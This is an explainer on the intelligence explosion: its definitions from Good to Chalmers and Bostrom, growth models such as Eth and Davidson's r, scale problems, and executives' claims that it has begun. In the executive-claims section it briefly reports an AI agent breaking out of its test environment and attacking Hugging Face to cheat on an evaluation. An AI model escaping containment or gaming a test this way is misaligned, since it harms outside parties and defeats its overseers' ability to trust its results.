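# Intelligence explosion: what the term means, what forms it can take, and whether one has begun

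## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is growth in intelligence that speeds itself up, because what intelligence produces is used to create more intelligence. The usual example is an artificial intelligence (AI) so good at AI research that it designs a better AI, which then designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Many people now call it the "singularity", though that word has other meanings too. Most accounts describe it as a future event, but since 2025 the heads of several leading AI companies have said that it has started or is close. Whether they are right depends first on what counts as an intelligence explosion.

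### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann held that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, but that machines above it could each build something more complex than themselves, and that this process could "become explosive". In 1951, Turing expected that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people. Good had a first version of the argument by 1959.

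Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) outlined a series of steps. People would begin with a machine whose potential matched a small lizard's. They would then spend many times as much on one with a baby's potential, and slightly more again on one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that point. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", as he explained in a note. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

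The famous version of the idea appeared in 1965 in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later authors, including Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010), quote the paragraph that defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

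1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses every person at that too.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than any person can. People designed the first one, so the machine can design something better than itself.
4. The same holds for the new machine, and for the one after that.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many retellings drop this condition, but Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

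Chalmers added the second half of step 3, which Good left unstated. The argument is most likely to fail at step 4. It assumes that the first machine is better at design than its designers, but that assumption doesn't determine how much better the second machine is or how long it takes to build. A machine that can design a better one also might not do so. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

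### How later authors changed the definition

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the outcome of the loop more than the loop itself. He used "the Singularity" to mean the change that follows when technology creates entities of greater than human intelligence, and he described four ways this could happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together as one superhuman entity. Interfaces might become so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

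Only the computers resemble Good's machine. Vinge thought it very likely that networks and interfaces were the easier road, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and he suggested that the internet might get there before anything else. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Much faster progress would follow, including the creation of still more intelligent entities. But faster progress alone did not qualify. Without superhuman minds, people would get only "a glut of technical riches". (Vinge is not wholly consistent here. One passage of the essay makes superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and another gives that place to the "intellectual runaway".)

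The philosopher David Chalmers again combined the process and the outcome, and added thresholds. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will come, AI+ will follow it, and AI++ will follow that, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. The argument allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, so the process could be slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

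The last step is a more exact version of Good's. Suppose each generation of machines can build a successor that is more intelligent by a fixed ratio, say 10 per cent. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1 to the power n, which exceeds 100 at the 49th generation. The argument depends on the ratio not shrinking. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to attack the argument.

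Chalmers also separated an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

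2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite within four years, though physical limits would stop this earlier. Yet the designers at the end might be no more intelligent than those at the start. Vinge had made the same point when he doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Conversely, each generation could be more intelligent than the last and still take just as long to build its successor. The two kinds of explosion are logically independent, though they would reinforce each other.

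Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also restated the argument without that assumption. This version needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, which systems use to build systems with more of the same skill. It also needs a second capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which increases along with the first.

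Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, wrote the loop as a rate equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An online reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it in words; in symbols it is

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the intelligence of a system, O is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply the effort. Beyond a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so a rise in I raises O, which raises I again. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how R changes. Bostrom classified takeoffs, the passage from human level to superintelligence, by how long they take: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. He gave no unit for I, so the equation helps organise an argument but cannot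 produce a forecast by itself.

### Mechanism, rate, result and bearer

These definitions include different kinds of requirements. Some concern the mechanism (intelligence must feed back into making more intelligence), some the rate (growth must accelerate, or at least be very fast), and some the result (ability must far exceed that of humans). Most of the definitions also assume that the intelligence that explodes belongs to some particular thing.

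| | Mechanism | Rate | Result | Bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Each machine designs a better one | Implied by the word "explosion"; no figure | Superhuman from the first machine onward | A machine and its successors |
| Vinge, 1993 | Expected to follow | Much faster progress | Superhuman intelligence, the "essence" | A computer, a network, computer-aided people or improved brains |
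| Chalmers, 2010 | Each generation builds the next | Within decades | AI++ | A line of systems, possibly including enhanced brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The system supplies its own optimisation power | From minutes to centuries | Superintelligence | One system |

An event can meet some of these requirements but not others. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so spending on hardware directly adds skilled labour. The world economy in his model doubles within months, but no mind in it is cleverer than a person. Yudkowsky (2013) cites the model in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but sets it aside because a general economic speed-up is a different thesis from Good's.

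The mechanism can also operate without producing much improvement. Chalmers considers a series of machines in which a first gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, forever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. If the gain stays at 10 per cent instead, a hundredfold increase takes 98 years when every generation needs two years, and just under four years when every generation also halves the time the next one needs. The mechanism and the result are the same in both cases, but hardly anyone would call the 98-year increase an "explosion".

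A superintelligence could also arrive without machines designing better machines. Human researchers might build one by ordinary work and then forbid it to design a successor. That would produce the superhuman entity Vinge described without starting the chain of machines Good described.

Another difficulty with rate is that it depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year climbs ever more steeply on an ordinary scale but in a straight line on a logarithmic one. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure for which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves room for dispute about any actual graph.

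Authors have been least strict about the requirement on the bearer, the thing that becomes more intelligent. Good imagined in 1962 that the machines would communicate so closely that "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Yudkowsky writes of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas go much further and argue that an explosion is already here and that its bearer is a society of people and machines. The standard picture, by contrast, includes all the requirements, with an AI system, or one laboratory's systems, taking over AI research, improving at an accelerating pace and soon becoming superintelligent.

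### How AI models are built

Good and Chalmers could leave open how a machine would design its successor. There is now a definite procedure for doing this, and most evidence about an intelligence explosion concerns parts of that procedure.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large calculation governed by billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict each word fragment from the ones before. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. After each batch of text, the program adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a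 good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program or proving a theorem, and an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to high scores. This stage gives current systems much of their skill at long chains of reasoning and at working for hours as agents that use a computer. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a machine can check the answer.

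Both stages depend on extensive experiments because nobody can work out from theory which network design, data mixture or scoring rule is best. Researchers try many variants on small models, keep those that give better results for the same computation, and combine them in a full-sized run, which is too expensive to repeat often. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with half the computation, it doubles a laboratory's effective compute (its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) without any new chips. Chips are scarce, and laboratories must divide them among experiments, full training runs and serving paying customers.

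A model can help to make the next model by writing code for experiments, proposing ideas, analysing results, and producing or grading training tasks. It does not rewrite itself as it runs. This process is close to Chalmers's line of machines, except that people still work at many points along it.

### Claims that it has begun

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main support for this claim is that researchers use AI to do AI research faster. While this is not a system updating its own code without help, Altman calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes other feedback loops, in which the money that AI earns pays for more data centres and robots may soon build more robots.

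The rate of progress is weaker evidence that takeoff has begun. Altman describes progress as an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so the curve gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025. His only figure for faster research is hearsay, that scientists report being two or three times as productive as before. He also says that superintelligence, the result of an intelligence explosion, is close, which concedes that it had not arrived.

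By 2026 the preferred word was "singularity", which makes the claims harder to assess because it has several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, uses it to mean a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects around 2045.

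Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has made the claim several times and on different grounds. In January 2026, LaPresse (2026) reported, Musk announced that "we have entered the technological singularity". He based this on the rate of progress, pointing to exponential growth from better algorithms, chips and data. Weeks later, he described Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). This time the claim was about a crowd of agents, much as in Vinge's scenario of a network that wakes up, although people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. In the summer, Musk based the claim on the result, saying that AI was already superhuman "at many things", though Good's definition requires it to be superhuman at all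 of them.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he told Google's developer conference in May, according to Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026). As evidence, he said that agents and AI coding had begun to work properly and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. The metaphor presents the singularity as a result that is near but not yet reached, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) connects the remark to his forecast that artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human abilities, could arrive in four years or sooner. Hassabis blurred this claim the same day by explaining that he uses "singularity" to mean the era we are in, which would mean it has already begun.

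Altman returned to the subject in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). His reason this time was that superintelligence was near, which ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see. Days before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. But Good, Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom do not make independent goals a condition. Good hoped the machine would be docile, and a docile machine could equally set off an intelligence explosion.

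The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a more damaging objection in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. As far as he knows, none of these executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions on their behalf, including Good's and Kurzweil's, and finds that the present situation meets none of them. For Good's standard, he lists ten tasks that an AI equal to the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that current systems can. The count bears on Musk's claim to a superhuman result but not on the mechanism, since an AI could speed up AI research while failing at most of the other tasks on such a list.

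As of August 2026, Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential", said that its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The same article notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Altman places the start of an explosion at the point where AI merely helps, much earlier than Good, whose argument starts only when a machine surpasses everyone at design. Such help can produce an explosion only if each round of it yields enough to drive the next.

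## When does self-improvement become an explosion?

An AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, which can die away, continue at a steady pace, or accelerate into an explosion. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. The loop becomes an explosion only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

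Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* around this contest. He asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He began with a simpler loop, the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. The reaction grows if k stays above 1 and dies out if k stays below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

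Yudkowsky applied k to AI as a metaphor. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which the work needed for each further gain rises exponentially, so returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of thought produce 3 units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000), then adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the total improvement only to 3.0013, and the process nearly stops. With k slightly above 1 there is "combustion", in which AIs join the world economy as a few more contributors and growth gradually speeds up. With k far above 1 there is an explosion. The argument for an explosion is that an AI could use its gains to give itself more hardware, higher speed and better algorithms, whereas people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster.

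Historical examples don't settle which case applies. Intel needed exponentially more research to keep improving its chips, yet they improved faster than the research budget grew. A fixed chess program got only steadily better with exponentially more computing power. But human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers all of these, and that people should model what causes each curve instead of choosing the one they prefer.

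The reactor also shows that the time per round matters. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would not have kept going. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. But with a constant k, the reaction grows only exponentially, so its doubling time never changes. In recent models, growth counts as an intelligence explosion only if the growth rate itself rises.

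### The condition r > 1

The best-known version is from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays the same, so only software can improve. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data.

One toy model starts with a single AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the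 second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1, and all the later ones happen within eight months of the start. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson express this as a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Let S be the level of software and R the total research effort to date, both starting at 1.

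1. By the definition of r, S = R^r.
2. AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so effort accumulates in proportion to the level of software: dR/dt = cS, where c is a constant.
3. Differentiating the first equation gives dS/dt = r × R^(r−1) × cS.
4. Since R = S^(1/r), the growth rate of software is

(dS/dt) / S = c × r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent 1 − 1/r is positive, so the growth rate rises as software improves. If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and the rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the rate falls.

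Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. That factor is about 0.71 for r = 2, exactly 1 for r = 1, and 2 for r = 0.5. If the first doubling takes six months, the time needed to reach each level is as follows.

| Doublings completed | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
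| 2 | 10.2 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 13.2 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 5 | 16.9 months | 30 months | 15.5 years |
| 10 (about 1,000 times better) | 19.8 months | 5 years | 511 years |

At r = 0.5, the loop runs forever, but software improves by the same amount every month, so growth is a straight line. The columns differ enormously in the end but very little at the start. After three months, software is 1.37 times its original level if r = 2, 1.41 times if r = 1 and 1.5 times if r = 0.5, so the explosive path is the lowest at that point. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the growth equation alone is not enough to work out how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. With noisy data, the first doubling would probably not be enough to tell them apart.

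Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times better within a year, which they considered roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time. By their definition, only r above 1 would count as an explosion, but a society trying to keep up might care more about how much software improves in the first year than about whether r exceeds 1.

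### What the condition leaves out

The derivation assumes that r stays constant, and Eth and Davidson give some reasons for this assumption. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles, and transistors and solar panels have followed this pattern for decades. They also argue that a field whose problems vary in difficulty over many orders of magnitude should need exponentially more work to keep progressing steadily. But much of this evidence concerns manufacturing rather than research, and they accept that the pattern might be an artefact.

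Economists use a slightly more general equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the level of technology, E is research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. If AI supplies the labour, so that E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A rises when λ is greater than β. Here r equals λ/β, so the threshold is again r = 1.

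Both versions treat research labour as a single quantity, which implausibly implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If both versions were right, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Radford.

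Tadepalli therefore splits research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and finds that two returns must both exceed 1 for an explosion. The efficiency return is how many times AI labour from the same chips doubles when total research effort doubles. The capability return is how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. With a limited number of human researchers, that limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the limit about sixfold.

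If only efficiency improves, AI labour gets cheaper, but progress is still limited by the work that people must do. Improving only capability means the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the smaller of the two returns, and a large gain in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other.

Computing power for experiments may impose another condition. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens if extra AI labour cannot replace that computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, the useful research effort then has an upper limit, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help, which the paper considers fairly implausible. (Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and how much these limits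 matter is a question for the evidence.)

### What the infinity means

With r = 2, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

6 + 4.2 + 3 + 2.1 + 1.5 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20.5 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into those 20.5 months, so S goes to infinity at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite, however short its doubling time.

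The equation must stop describing the real world before month 21, when it predicts infinitely good software. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes that prediction. In the example, the tenth doubling takes eight days, the twentieth six hours and the thirtieth 11 minutes. In that time the AI would have to find, test and start using an improvement. Signals take time to cross a chip, so improvements can't come arbitrarily fast. As Eth and Davidson point out, a fixed stock of hardware can also run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best.

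These limits could still be a long way off. Yudkowsky calculated that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than a human brain's, because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. That is about 20 doublings. Growth can follow a hyperbola over that whole range before it flattens out, which might be too late to matter to the people living through it.

Ord's own objection to the infinity is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in rounds that each take some time, called the generation time. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and finite gains from those rounds can't add up to infinity. Infinitely many rounds fit only if they keep getting shorter fast enough, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, where each round takes half as long as the last.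 In that case, even the same small gain each round adds up to infinity. But the halving has to continue forever, which Ord considers very unlikely because training and testing a model will always take some minimum time.

Many kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never become infinite. Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Its growth rate is rising, but if the pattern continues, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord expects an explosion to look something like this for a while. Research would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and slow down as improvements ran out.

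Measurements over a short period therefore can't prove whether growth will become infinite, unless one assumes the shape of the curve in advance. A measured r above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range measured, but whether the acceleration lasts depends on later values of r and the generation time. A speed-up can also be dangerous without this kind of acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

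### The problem of scale

All of these calculations depend on AI having a level that can double. This is reasonable for software efficiency but far from obvious for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that a rescaled measure could defeat the argument for an explosion. Suppose, for example, that an AI takes the same exam every year and its score rises by ten percentage points each time.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
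|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Questions per mistake | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

The AI's number of correct answers rises in a straight line, so its relative growth falls, from 20 per cent in the first year to 11 per cent in the last. Its number of questions per mistake grows by 25 per cent, then 33, then 50, then 100, and becomes infinite in year 5. This second measure follows a perfect hyperbola, but its infinite value means only that the AI got full marks.

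Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a popular measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

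Taking the logarithm of a quantity can hide its acceleration, but if the quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore considers infinite growth less dependent on the choice of measure than growth that is only faster than exponential. The choice still matters, because a percentage score on the exam can't exceed 100 however much the AI changes.

In 2018, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to argue against Good. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, the post argued, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion.

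But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Ord notes that the same chess programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This doesn't support Good's argument, because winning odds measure the ability to design machines no better than Elo points do. The relevant measure would be how much sooner a better machine finishes its successor, which chess ratings don't show.

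Benchmark scores have the same weakness. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts measures by which changes of scale preserve their meaning. Some scores only rank systems. Others, including some statistical capability scores, also make the gaps between systems comparable but have an arbitrary zero. On such a scale, a model that goes from 50 to 100 has not become twice as capable, because adding 100 to every score would preserve the scale's meaning but turn the same gain into a move from 150 to 200.

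Statements about how many times more capable AI has become need a unit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, extrapolates a trend to an AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" by 2030. People can test this prediction if 5,000 refers to the length of tasks, but the number has no clear meaning as a measure of general intelligence. The paper also leaves open whether the trend carries over to real-world tasks.

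Some quantities, such as effective compute, do have meaningful ratios, since doubling effective compute is equivalent to having twice as many chips. But effective compute measures an input, and Ord doubts that even unlimited amounts would produce skill at tasks where nobody can reliably grade the answers.

The computation needed to achieve a fixed result also has a natural zero and a clear unit. According to OpenAI figures that Eth and Davidson cite, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. This measure works only for results that somebody could already achieve, because if an AI does something previously impossible, there is no earlier figure to compare.

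Research time saved is the measure that comes closest to what people mean by an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines one as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A laboratory that makes a year's progress in three months is working four times as fast, however intelligence is measured. The difficulty is estimating how long the same progress would have taken without AI.

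Eth and Davidson choose the unit for r similarly, counting an improvement in ability as a "doubling" of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the existing AI would. The threshold for an explosion depends on this unit. Measuring software by the square of this quantity would double r, but the threshold would then be 2 instead of 1, and every doubling of the research workforce would take as long as before. Tadepalli's returns avoid the problem in a similar way, because they divide technology's effect on research by the growing difficulty of ideas, which cancels out any stretching of the technology scale. Eth and Davidson admit that their unit is "murkier" while people still do part of the research.

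## Can an intelligence explosion be partial?

The calculations with r assume that AI does all of the research, that only software improves, and that r never changes. In practice, people might go on doing part of the research, AI might improve chips as well as software, or the gains might run out after a few doublings. AI could also improve much faster in one subject than in others, as it did in mathematics in 2026. Whether any of these cases is an intelligence explosion depends mostly on whether the AI's output is used to make better AI.

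### Software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows. Better chips, or more of them, can run more AI workers and train more capable ones.

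The authors expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research requires physical experiments and relies more on know-how that specialists outside the AI companies pass on through apprenticeship. Chip production needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics. The earlier feedback loops would keep running when the later ones began, so the authors distinguish three explosions, each of which adds a loop to the one before.

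| Explosion | Longest delay in a round | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About three months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of the existing chips and best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to make a new stock of chips | 75% | 10^18 times | Also the chip industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
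| Full stack, including chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10^23 times | Also owners of mines, power plants and factories, including in China and the Gulf states |

The chances rise down the table partly because physical production has more favourable returns than research. If robots can do all the work of making robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build more, even if the robots never improve. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. For chip technology, each doubling of research effort has historically produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. The evidence for software is less clear, so its estimated odds are about even. All of these figures are very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

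The limits are even more speculative. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10^29 calculations, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching human learning would make training 100,000 times more efficient, which accounts for five of software's 12 factors of ten. The other seven are a guess about how far AI could surpass the brain. Chip technology adds six, which takes it to a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chip production adds five using energy captured on Earth, and nine more if solar panels in space collected the sun's entire output. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone would allow about four more such jumps, and the full stack seven or eight.

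The delays make it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, since training a single model takes months. But the delays could shrink as AI improves the technology. The authors consider it conceivable that effective compute would eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as when they wrote. They cite fruit flies as evidence that it is physically possible for the factories to grow this fast. A pair of flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, so the number of small brains doubles in about a day. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that flexible chips might take longer to make.

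The leader in a software explosion already owns everything it needs, so one country or even one company could pull far ahead before anyone else could respond. The authors warn that the company's leaders might use the AI to stage a coup. If progress also requires new chips, the leader depends on suppliers in several countries, and if it requires new factories, countries that can build quickly gain influence. But power is spread more widely in these cases only if the software loop is weak. In the authors' "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. Whoever controlled that AI might be far ahead before new factories made a difference.

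All three explosions fit the basic meaning of the term, because what AI produces goes into making more AI. But Ord would object to the word "intelligence" in some versions. If software only becomes more efficient, the same chips run more copies of an equally clever AI, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Factories that only made more chips would have the same effect. Ord considers such models a lower bound, however, because the extra copies could also try to make AI more intelligent.

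### When people still do part of the work

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where people do almost all of the work and AI only helps. This usage is convenient, but it covers both a one-time speed-up and a speed-up that keeps growing.

Suppose that people need a year to do the tasks behind some amount of AI progress, and that AI then learns to do half of those tasks almost instantly. If the tasks must happen one after another, people still need six months for the rest, so progress is twice as fast. When AI can do three quarters of the tasks, progress is four times as fast, and at seven eighths it is eight times as fast. Each time the human share halves, the pace doubles. But if the human share then stays at one eighth, the pace stays at eight times the original, however much better AI becomes at its own tasks.

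An explosion can therefore begin while people still do some of the work, as long as each improvement allows AI to take over more of it. Davidson and colleagues suggest measuring this transition by comparing how much faster research would go with 1 per cent more AI workers and with 1 per cent more people. The transition begins when the AI effect reaches a tenth of the human one and ends when it reaches nine tenths, though they call these cut-offs arbitrary. The transition could take months or decades, and progress at the end might be twice as fast as at the start or 100 times as fast.

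A lasting eightfold speed-up would be an intelligence explosion on some definitions but not on others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) requires only that years of advances take months or less, and eight times the usual pace would fit two years of advances into three months. Davidson and colleagues would also accept very fast progress that never accelerates further. Tadepalli's definition would exclude a constant speed-up, because it requires that every 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, and that this continue without end.

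No real process could pass Tadepalli's test if it were taken literally, because every technology has limits. The definition is better suited to classifying mathematical models than to deciding what has happened in a laboratory. The looser definition is too broad, because it would count a sudden gain that never led to another. For a speed-up that still involves people, the useful evidence is whether the results of the last round are still increasing the pace. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI's help had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

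### Slow takeoffs and fizzles

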